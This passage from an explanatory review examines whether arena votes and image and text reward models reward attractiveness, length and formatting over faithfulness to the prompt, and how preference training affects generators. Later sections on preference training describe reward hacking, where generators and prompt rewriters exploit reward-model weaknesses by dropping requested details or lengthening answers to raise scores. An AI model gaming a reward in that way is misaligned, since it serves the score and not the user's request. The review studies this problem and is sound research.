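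This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that voters valued correctness over looks, because PSNR and SSIM don't measure looks. They mostly reward a model for changing little of the image. Bagel-Think had a much better PSNR than GPT-Image (24.7 against 16.6), even though it scored only 33% on the questions and GPT-Image scored 52%. Voters might have preferred GPT-Image's charts because they were correct, because they looked cleaner, or both. Zhuo and colleagues describe the votes only as human preferences, so voters may not have been asked specifically about correctness. A separate rating of how attractive each chart looked would have made the comparison much more useful.

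Edits are also unusually easy for raters to judge. Each instruction changes one main element, so raters know where to look, whereas a chart made from a long description can have errors anywhere.

As with images, looks may decide more votes as models improve. In the same study, most models got fewer than half the details right when drawing diagrams from written descriptions, but the newer Nano Banana 2.0 got 92% right.

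### Web pages and apps

Code Arena, Arena's site for web development, works much like Arena's text version, except that visitors compare two working websites. Visitors to the rival Design Arena can also try the sites themselves, according to *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). But voters may not click anything, and a site's first view shows most of its polish and few of its faults.

Some voters clearly do more than glance at the sites they compare. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a paper partly by Arena staff, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 Code Arena votes from people who had spent one to ten minutes using the two sites. The researchers then tested how well an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could predict these votes from different kinds of evidence.

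| What the judge received | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot of the first view | 67.6% |
| Code, the screenshot and a record of someone using the site | 69.1% |

(The "someone" was an AI agent that clicked, typed and scrolled.)

The gain from the last step is small, but it suggests that votes depend partly on things the first view doesn't show. A record of use shows whether the buttons work, but it also shows animations and further pages, which can be attractive or ugly. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the screenshot or the record than with code alone, possibly because it is bad at using visual evidence.

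The researchers dropped votes from anyone who had spent less than a minute on the sites, the people most likely to have judged by what they saw first. The results therefore can't show how common quick votes are or how they differ from slower ones.

People who want to use an app notice when it fails. Chi and colleagues also studied conversations in which Arena users asked an AI agent to build a game and then complained about the result, for instance that the player fell through the platforms. They compiled 323 broken requirements from these complaints. An AI judge recognized 63.0% of them when it could read only the code and 71.1% when it could play the game, so some faults are hard to find without playing. But a complaint shows only that someone noticed a fault, and a person who wants a working game has more reason to keep playing than a visitor comparing two demos.

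### Comparing votes with functional tests

Liu and colleagues at Tencent had an AI agent explore each app like a software tester, for at most 100 steps. When the agent stopped reaching new parts of the code, another AI model suggested what to try next. AI judges then scored the app for aesthetics, usability and how well it met the requirements in the prompt. The resulting ranking of 17 models had a 0.89 correlation with Code Arena's. The scores also matched people's choice of winner in 85.3% of 197 comparisons from an internal arena.

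That agreement is high, but the overall score mixes looks with function, so the agreement doesn't show which of them voters cared about. No model led on all three criteria, so comparing each criterion separately with the votes would be informative.

The automated ranking in *ArtifactsBench* (2025) agreed closely with that of WebDev Arena, a site where people vote on models' web development work, but placed the model o3-mini slightly higher than voters did. The paper attributes this to strengths in the code, such as robustness and speed, that voters may undervalue. Some of these strengths are hard to notice in a short visit, and others, such as how easily a programmer could extend the code, may not matter to a visitor.

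When votes and a functional test disagree, the test may be wrong, because an AI agent running it can fail to find a working button. Chi and colleagues note that in an earlier benchmark, *WebDevJudge* (2025), an agent that used the sites judged them less accurately than the best models that only inspected them, because the agent made mistakes planning and carrying out its actions.

Instructions can also make human raters test functions. For *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators checked every requirement before considering looks, and an app that didn't start lost automatically. They disagreed mostly about functions they had to try, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly. The four evaluators for *WebViSE* (2026) also had to use both sites, but then gave a single overall preference based on the request, the design and the experience of using the site. A beautiful page with a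 broken filter should do worse under *WebCoder*'s instructions than under *WebViSE*'s, even if every evaluator finds the fault.

### How faults differ from those in still images

A rater can see immediately that a requested bottle is missing from a still image. A fault in a video may last only half a second, and a broken "Save" button on a web page may go unnoticed until someone presses it. Faults that raters miss should therefore explain more of the advantage of good looks in web pages than in still images, especially among people who vote quickly. Charts are closer to still images because everything is visible at once, but a wrong number can look as tidy as the right one.

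Looks should also be easier to separate from correctness in charts and web pages than in generated images. The same program can draw a chart in two styles without changing a number, and a designer can change a page's colours, fonts and spacing without touching the code behind its buttons. It is much harder to get an image generator to change the light in a picture while keeping every object the same.

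An arena could also disable one button on a random half of a page's copies and record which voters press it. If the broken copies won almost as often as the working ones, the record would help explain why. Voters who never pressed the button couldn't have known about the fault. Those who pressed it, saw nothing happen and still chose the page probably liked it anyway. There is no such record for the cookie and the bottles, because nobody can see whether a rater counted.

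## Do reward models rank beauty above the prompt?

Some reward models rank beauty above the prompt, at least when the prompt asks for something unattractive. In one test of such prompts, HPSv3, a reward model from 2025, chose the image that fitted the prompt only 38% of the time. Other reward models mostly chose correctly, so training on human votes doesn't always have this effect. It is less clear how often reward models favor beauty over the prompt with ordinary prompts, which rarely ask for ugliness.

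### How a reward model learns from votes

Image reward models such as PickScore learn from votes on pairs of images. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores disagree with the vote. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the standard form, where $r_w$ is the score of the winning image and $r_l$ the score of the losing one:

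$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the vote. Suppose someone voted for the four-bottle still life, but the model scores it 1 and the correct snapshot 2. The model gives that vote a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Training on the vote raises the still life's score and lowers the snapshot's. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would fall to 0.31.

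As with arena scores, the voter's reason plays no part in this calculation.

More votes don't solve the problem if the prettier image is usually also the more faithful one. Let the score be $aA + bF$, where $A$ is appeal and $F$ is faithfulness. If one image leads by the same margin $d$ on both, the difference in scores is

$$r_w - r_l = (a + b) \times d$$

so the votes determine only the sum of $a$ and $b$. A model that scores nothing but looks fits them as well as one that scores nothing but faithfulness. The two models would disagree only on pairs where beauty and faithfulness conflict. Real datasets do contain such pairs, but the model learns from them only which image people chose.

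### Can reward models see the mistake?

Like a rater, a reward model may fail to detect a fault such as the missing bottle. Su and colleagues tested this by giving each model a correct and an incorrect caption for the same image, so that differences in beauty between images couldn't affect the result. On Winoground, where the two captions arrange the same things differently, HPSv3 scored the correct caption higher 66.9% of the time and PickScore 54.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, reached 83.4% without any training on image preferences.

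Su and colleagues conclude that preference training damaged HPSv3's ability to read images. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its starting point, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports starting from Qwen2-VL, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on the ImageReward votes, and it became substantially worse at these tests even when they changed only a small part of it.

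The results for counting are mixed. On one test PickScore was right 52.8% of the time and HPSv3 62.7%, but on another, with up to ten objects, they reached 73.8% and 87.2%. Either model might therefore score the still life higher only because it did not detect the missing bottle.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that researchers at Arena trained on about 5 million votes. They randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make the model less sensitive to such features. They still consider preference votes "largely blind" to whether an image includes every requested object, because such details are sparse in the votes. Some developers train a separate reward model for faithfulness (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026).

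### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when looks and instructions conflict. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that annotators normally mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

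The reward models scored both images against the rewritten prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the image that fitted the prompt better. MPS is a reward model trained on the MHP votes, and HPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are successive models in one series. BLIP and CLIP score how well an image matches a text and were not trained on preferences.

| Model | Share correct |
|---|---|
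| BLIP | 0.965 |
| CLIP | 0.913 |
| PickScore | 0.851 |
| HPS | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 |
| MPS | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 |

In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture. The reward model HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to an image that matched that description and 11.56 to a clean one.

The HPS series got worse at this test with each version, although HPSv3 predicts ordinary preference votes better than its predecessors. Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a technical failure, since these models were built to find images that most people like. They object to using such a score when a user has asked for something else.

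The language model that rewrote the prompts also supplied the correct answers. Its judgments agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Guo and colleagues dropped pairs that the model rated as ties, which probably removed many of the harder cases.

A less obvious problem is that the image made from the rewritten prompt was usually the correct answer, in about nine pairs out of ten for most of the models. This figure is inferred by comparing the accuracy and F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report, since F1 gives no credit for correctly choosing the other image. A model that always chose the image from the rewritten prompt, the uglier of the two, would have scored about 0.9, so the high scores of BLIP and CLIP don't prove that they are sensitive to the details of the prompts. HPSv3's low score is harder to dismiss, because it chose the conventional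 image more than half the time when the prompt described the other one.

### Emotions, photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test that varied only the emotion in a picture. They used the image generator Nano Banana to make images expressing happiness, then edit them to show anger, fear or sadness. The prompt described the negative emotion, so the edited image was the right choice.

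| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

A model that couldn't recognize anger would be right about half the time. HPSv3 was right 19% of the time, so it must have favoured the happy version. ImageReward's results for anger and fear are close to chance. This could mean that it doesn't recognize these emotions, or that it does but a bias toward happy faces cancels out the effect.

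Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked deliberate. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that included the style and one that left it out. An image generator then made a clean picture from the caption without the style. HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style, and rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for pictures imitating the flaws of old film and other analogue media.

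This result seems strong because the caption described the photograph and the generator never received the part about style. A generated picture also differs from a photograph in other ways, so polish may not explain the whole gap. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) similarly reports that standard reward models often overemphasize bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. The still life would benefit from at least one of these.

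The test on paintings is less convincing. About 10,000 real paintings received an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on the model's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the captions did describe them. But the leaderboard's images came from other prompts, and the test doesn't show HPSv3 scoring a prettier image above a painting that fitted the same prompt better.

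All these tests are designed to make visual appeal conflict with following the prompt. They show which one a model tends to favor in such a conflict, but not how often these conflicts occur.

### Attractive faces score higher

Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models share the bias they had found in people. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used an editing model to change 40 attributes one at a time, including age, hair colour and attractiveness. They applied each edit at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. They then had each reward model score the images against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

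Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP or for an aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on votes on generated images.

Editing a face to be more attractive may also change its age, its shape or the quality of the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels. Its scores correlated with the labels at 0.35 in both collections, a weaker correlation than with the edited faces.

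The caption didn't mention attractiveness, so giving a higher score to an attractive face doesn't violate it. The audit shows that these models reward attractiveness even when the caption doesn't ask for it, which could decide which image scores higher when two are about equally faithful. When a language model wrote a more detailed caption for each image, the link between score and attractiveness tended to weaken, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

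Mannering and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to ImageReward's annotators may explain why it is less affected. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single model that also differs from the others in its design and in how annotators scored the images. The explanation also doesn't fit well with Guo and colleagues' main test, where PickScore did better than ImageReward even though PickScore's ratings are strongly linked to attractiveness. A model can favor pretty faces when the prompt doesn't specify looks and still favor the matching image when the prompt asks for something ugly.

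In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. ImageReward and HPS generally ranked images of White people highest.

### How HPSv3's data leave out disagreement

Guo and colleagues partly attribute HPSv3's narrow taste to how its developers, Ma and colleagues, chose annotators and votes. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. To qualify, an annotator had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 random pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 90% of the time would have about a 96% chance of passing, but someone who agrees 70% of the time would have only a 24% chance. The test therefore screens out attentive people whose tastes differ from the artists', as well as careless people.

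Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair of images, under guidelines that told them to consider more than the match between text and image. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs whose result had at least 95% confidence. This confidence differs from the share of annotators who agreed. In one example in the supplement to *HPSv3*, eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 98%.

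Filtering of this kind can make a small majority look almost unanimous. Suppose 60% of people prefer the still life and 40% the snapshot. Nine annotators judge each such pair, and the filter keeps a pair if at least eight agree. Only about 7% of the pairs would survive, and about 95% of those would be labelled as wins for the still life, because at least eight votes for the snapshot are very unlikely. By comparison, a pair on which 95% of people agreed would survive 93% of the time.

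The filter keeps pairs on which people largely agree, whether or not they chose the more attractive image. For example, it would keep a pair in which nearly everyone chose a plain image because the attractive one showed a dog instead of a cookie. It drops pairs on which people disagree, which probably include many where beauty and faithfulness conflict or where some people like an unconventional style. HPSv3 attaches a margin of uncertainty to each score, but it still predicts one shared preference instead of several different ones.

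Guo and colleagues overstate the filter's reach when they write that HPSv3 was trained only on high-agreement pairs. According to the supplement, the filter applied to 652,000 of about 1.5 million pairs, or 43%. A filtering model selected another 250,000 from HPD v2. The remaining 41% came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney users, apparently without any such filter.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the filtering caused HPSv3's failures. Ma and colleagues have trained separate versions of the model on HPD v2, ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, so researchers could run Guo and colleagues' prompts on those versions. If the version trained on Pick-a-Pic passed and the standard one failed, the cause would be the data rather than the model's design.

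### Can a score punish rich images?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make the opposite complaint. They argue that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP undervalue beautiful, detailed images, because those models learned to match images with texts and a short prompt describes only a little of a rich image. They approximate CLIP's score as

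$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\text{shared information}}{\sqrt{\text{information in prompt} \times \text{information in image}}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images include all 4. A plain image with 9 units in total scores 4/√36, or 0.67. A richer image with 16 units scores 4/√64, or 0.5, although it is just as faithful. Adding a vase of flowers behind the cookie and the five bottles would therefore lower the score.

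Ba and colleagues tested this by adding a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Newer generators had made the added images from more detailed versions of the prompts. CLIP scored the new image above the voters' favourite 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0% and PickScore 75.4%. An aesthetics predictor did so 77.8% of the time.

These figures support a milder version of the complaint. CLIP showed almost no preference for or against the richer image, while PickScore usually scored it higher. Ba and colleagues ranked the richer image first by design, so the test assumes that people would prefer it, but someone who wanted only a cookie and five bottles might not want the flowers.

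Ba and colleagues' argument raises another doubt about BLIP and CLIP as measures of prompt following. Some of Guo and colleagues' prompts asked for qualities such as poor clarity, which leave less information in the image. If matching scores favour images with little in them, BLIP and CLIP may have selected some of the correct images for that reason rather than because they matched the prompt.

### Text reward models and style

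Text reward models have a similar bias towards length and formatting. For *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Arena's votes in which people had preferred the shorter answer. The losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 33% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. After they edited the models to rely less on such features, the average rose to 51%.

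The original figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the researchers selected only votes that the longer answer had lost. A model that always chose the longer answer would score zero on this test, yet it could still agree with most of an arena's votes. The result shows that these models tend to favor length and formatting even when voters didn't.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also used a harder set of existing test pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. These pairs came with benchmark labels for the better answer, so the result doesn't depend on which arena votes the researchers selected. The five models chose the better answer in 26% of chat pairs, 32% of coding pairs and 41% of mathematics pairs, but in 85% of safety pairs. Style therefore doesn't always determine their choices, though in ordinary conversation it seems to outweigh quality most of the time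 when the two conflict.

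## What does training on these preferences do to generators?

Training on a preference score tends to make a generator's images more conventionally attractive but can also make them less faithful to the prompt. The loss of faithfulness is clearest when the prompt asks for something plain, dark or sad. On ordinary prompts, some generators got worse at following instructions, while others improved in both looks and faithfulness.

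### How a small weight on looks is amplified

Training searches for outputs with high scores, so it can exploit a weakness in the scoring that rarely matters when people compare two typical images. The simplest such search, best-of-n, generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose a score gives faithfulness a weight of 80% and appeal a weight of 20%, each on a scale from 0 to 10. For "1 cookie and five bottles", a missing bottle costs one point of faithfulness. The generator makes three kinds of image (all the numbers are invented):

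| Kind of image | Share of images | Faithfulness | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary looks | 60% | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| One bottle missing, ordinary looks | 38% | 9 | 4 | 8.0 |
| One bottle missing, spectacular looks | 2% | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |

A single image is correct 60% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 4 images is correct 90% of the time. But this falls to 72% for the highest-scoring of 16 and 13% for the highest-scoring of 100, because a large batch almost always contains a spectacular image with a missing bottle. A developer who stopped at four images would rightly conclude that the score improves faithfulness.

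This result depends on the assumption that none of the spectacular images are correct. If 60% of them were correct, the same rate as for the other images, the highest-scoring image out of 100 would be correct about 83% of the time. So including looks in the score causes the problem only if the highest-scoring images also tend to be less faithful.

Preference-based training changes the generator itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, gives the standard objective. In the notation used earlier for PickScore, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the image, training maximizes

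$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the images that the generator $p$ produces. The second measures how far $p$ has drifted from the original generator $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The generator that maximizes this objective produces images with probability

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, the spectacular image scores 0.4 points higher than the correct one, so training multiplies the odds of generating it rather than the correct one by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.4$, the factor is 2.7 and 85% of the trained generator's images are correct. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 55 and 35% are correct. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is almost 3,000 and only 1% are correct. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) therefore keeps more of the images correct, but it also limits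 how much the generator can improve.

A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can amplify small differences further. It generates several images for one prompt and converts each score $r_i$ into

$$\frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) warns that this division can turn marginal differences into extreme training signals. For example, scores of 8.80, 8.81, 8.82 and 8.83 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would. If every image in a group has four bottles, the group can't teach the generator to draw five, and slight differences in looks may determine which image it learns from.

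### Prompts that ask for plainness

Guo and colleagues also used their pairs of ordinary and rewritten captions from the previous section to compare generators. The table covers the images made from the rewritten captions, which asked for flaws. The HPSv3 score measures how well each image matches the ordinary caption, which doesn't ask for flaws, so a high score means that the image still looks conventionally good. The drop is how much lower this image scored than the one the same generator made from the ordinary caption. The last column comes from a judging model trained on detailed human ratings, and a lower figure means that more of the requested flaws are present.

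| Generator | Trained towards | HPSv3 score | Drop | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some aesthetic training | 9.1 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 12.8 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| PrefFlux | A test of complex prompts | 10.2 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| SDXL | Base model | 4.4 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Playground v2.5 | Aesthetics | 7.1 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
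| SD3.5 Medium | Base model | 6.5 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | A test of objects, counts and positions | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 2.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |

When prompted for images with flaws, the three generators trained for aesthetics (DanceFlux, Playground and the PickScore version of SD3.5 Medium) all made more conventionally attractive images than their base models. The differences are significant on both HPSv3 and the judge's score (p < 0.00001).

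The HPSv3 difference alone would be weak evidence, because aesthetic training should raise that score for every image. The drop in score when the prompt asks for flaws is more informative. Flux Dev's score fell almost three times as far as that of DanceFlux, whose images barely changed. Playground doesn't fit this pattern. Its score fell slightly more than SDXL's, probably because its ordinary images scored much higher.

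Guo and colleagues also used a language model to compare how well each generator's two images matched the request for flaws. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's second image matched the request no better than its first. DanceFlux and Playground both succeeded significantly less often than their base models, but SD3.5 Medium trained on PickScore did not (p = 0.57).

That last result could still be consistent with the table, because even a slight improvement over the first image counted as a success. The PickScore version may have followed the request about as often as its base model, but less fully. Its BLIP score was also no lower than the base model's (0.942 against 0.938). DanceFlux had a BLIP score of 0.813, compared with 0.893 for Flux Dev.

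### Angry, fearful and sad faces

Requests for negative emotions gave similar results. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 emotionally neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion and filled it with each of four emotions. They cropped each image to the face and used BLIP to score how well it showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
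| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| PrefFlux | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SD3.5 Large | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux scored lowest on all three negative emotions. Guo and colleagues report that it usually drew a neutral or even positive face instead of the requested one. But it scored slightly above average on happiness, so a general inability to draw emotions evidently doesn't explain the failures.

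Each figure is an average over only 30 images, and BLIP is imperfect at recognizing fear, so the small differences between Flux Dev, PrefFlux and Flux Krea may mean little.

### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

Finished generators can differ in more than their preference training, so comparing them leaves some doubt about the cause. Mannering and colleagues ran a better-controlled test using ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged. An image generator starts from random noise, and ReNO adjusts that noise step by step to raise the finished image's reward.

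One experiment tested three generators with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Each generator produced 5,000 images, with 20 steps of adjustment per image. A separate model predicted each face's attractiveness from 0 to 1. For PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, which followed the prompt less well from the start, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

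HPSv2.1 scored PixArt-α's images against the same prompt, and its average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces matched the prompt less closely. The generator and prompt stayed the same, so optimizing for a higher score must have caused the change. The attractiveness predictor agreed with human labels only 81% of the time and may partly respond to cleaner images, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large increase.

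In a smaller, 50-step version of the test, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. According to a classifier, 61 of the 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Almost all the faces whose estimated age group changed moved to a younger one.

Training the generator itself had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both models, predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training. The small generator's faces also became younger and more often female, and many non-white faces became white. Not all of these changes are harmful, since training also removed some visible defects, and a younger face doesn't violate a prompt that leaves age open. But users who don't specify age may see less variety.

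### Ordinary prompts

Few people ask for an ugly picture, so it matters more whether preference-based training harms performance on ordinary requests. The harm was large in one experiment from *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared versions of Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1.

| Version of Flux Dev | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Aesthetics predictor |
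|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 6.42 |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 6.07 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 5.89 |

GenEval tests things like the number and position of objects, so it would penalize the four-bottle still life. Both training methods lowered the GenEval score by about a fifth. They also lowered the score from a separate aesthetics predictor, so the generator didn't clearly trade faithfulness for beauty. It may have learned features that HPSv2.1 scores highly but other measures of beauty do not. Chen and colleagues describe glossy, overexposed images, nearly identical faces for prompts about different people, and failures to produce black-and-white images when asked.

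*AutoRubric-T2I* reports more mixed results for SD3.5 Medium on two instruction-following benchmarks, each with a short and a long version of its prompts.

| Training | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 66.1 |

Training on HPSv3 lowered the generator's scores on UniGenBench++ and raised them on TIIF. On UniGenBench++, its score for producing requested styles fell from 87.6 to 81.2 on short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 on long ones. On TIIF, the largest gain was in drawing legible text, where its score rose from 45.7 to 62.0 on short prompts. Training on PickScore did not lower the overall score on either benchmark, so the effect depends on the reward model.

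In one example of lost faithfulness, the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

### Why some generators improve in both respects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small and a large version of the image generator Janus-Pro using rewards from an HPS-series reward model, an object detector that checks for requested objects, or both. GPT-4o then scored the images separately for faithfulness, aesthetics and other qualities.

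| Reward used in training | Small: faithfulness | Small: aesthetics | Large: faithfulness | Large: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.291 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.319 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.676 |

Training on HPS made both versions' images more attractive. It also made the small version more faithful but the large version slightly less so. The best-of-n example suggests a possible reason. A weak generator may often produce images that are both ugly and wrong, so favouring the attractive ones also removes many errors. A stronger generator makes fewer such images, so it has fewer errors to remove this way and more faithfulness to lose. This is only a guess, and the large version's loss is small enough that it may be due to chance.

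Combining the two rewards produced the most faithful images from both versions, and it made the large version's images more attractive than HPS alone did. Chen and colleagues recovered much of Flux Dev's lost faithfulness by adding CLIP to the reward. When they trained with Flow-GRPO, adding CLIP raised the GenEval score from 0.517 to 0.636, close to the 0.663 before training. But adding CLIP is not always enough. DanceFlux was trained on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP and still did badly on requests for flaws.

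Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, saw a similar contrast without changing the image generator. They trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts for it. The reward was HPSv3 in one run and the judgment of Gemini 3 Flash in another, which they told to consider both faithfulness and aesthetics. The table shows how often Flux Dev's images from the rewritten prompts beat its images from the original prompts, with ties counted as half a win.

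| Reward used in training | Win rate according to HPSv3 | Win rate according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini | 57.5% | 60.3% |

With HPSv3 as the reward, the language model learned to leave out small but important details of the request, so the generator made attractive images from prompts that no longer described what the user wanted. With Gemini as the reward, the images did better on both measures. The 12.5% doesn't reflect faithfulness alone, because Gemini's judgments also depended on looks. But since HPSv3 preferred the same images, a fall in faithfulness is the most likely explanation for such a low figure.

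Even training on HPSv3 did not always cause losses. When the language model wrote only negative prompts, which list things to keep out of an image, training on HPSv3 gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 win rates of 74% according to HPSv3 and 57% according to Gemini. Terms like "blurry" or "low resolution" can improve a picture without removing anything from the request.

*Z-Reward* (2026) reports that training with its reward model raised the generator's scores for faithfulness, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility together. Those scores are weak evidence on their own because they come from the reward model that guided the training. But professional annotators who didn't know which generator had made which image also preferred the trained one, by a net margin of 41.3%. They gave only an overall preference, so this is evidence that the images improved, but not specifically that they became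 more faithful.

Of the generators Guo and colleagues tested, Nano Banana handled requests for flaws best, and it also makes attractive images when the prompt calls for them. A generator can therefore do both, but Nano Banana's training isn't public, so its results don't show how to achieve this.

Flux Krea did best in the Flux family. The company Krea trained it on its own team's taste to avoid the typical look of AI images, arguing that an average of many people's tastes satisfies nobody. This training may have helped, but Flux Krea also started from a rawer version of the model than Flux Dev, which may explain its advantage instead.

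Training on tests of faithfulness helped only a little with these unusual requests. After training on GenEval, SD3.5 Medium included slightly more of the requested flaws. PrefFlux had a slightly higher BLIP score for matching its prompts than Flux Dev (0.917 against 0.893), but its images for those prompts looked more conventional. Training on tests that check objects and positions may do little to teach a generator to make a picture dim or blurry on request.

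### Longer answers from language models

In text, the corresponding problem is length. A language model can usually lengthen an answer more easily than make it more accurate, so a reward model that favours long answers gives it an easy way to raise its score.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go*, using reward models trained on three public preference datasets. Much of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward that measured only length still reproduced most of the improvement over the original model. Their attempts to limit length worked in some settings but not others.

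The extra text may have made some answers more complete. But a reward based only on length doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the rise in preference scores was poor evidence that the answers had become more accurate.

The reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested in 2026 still favoured long answers, so training on one of them without correcting for this bias would probably lengthen answers. But finished models vary, and GPT-5.3's answers in Compar:IA were relatively concise, so developers can evidently resist any remaining pressure towards length.

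## Do arena leaderboards measure instruction following?

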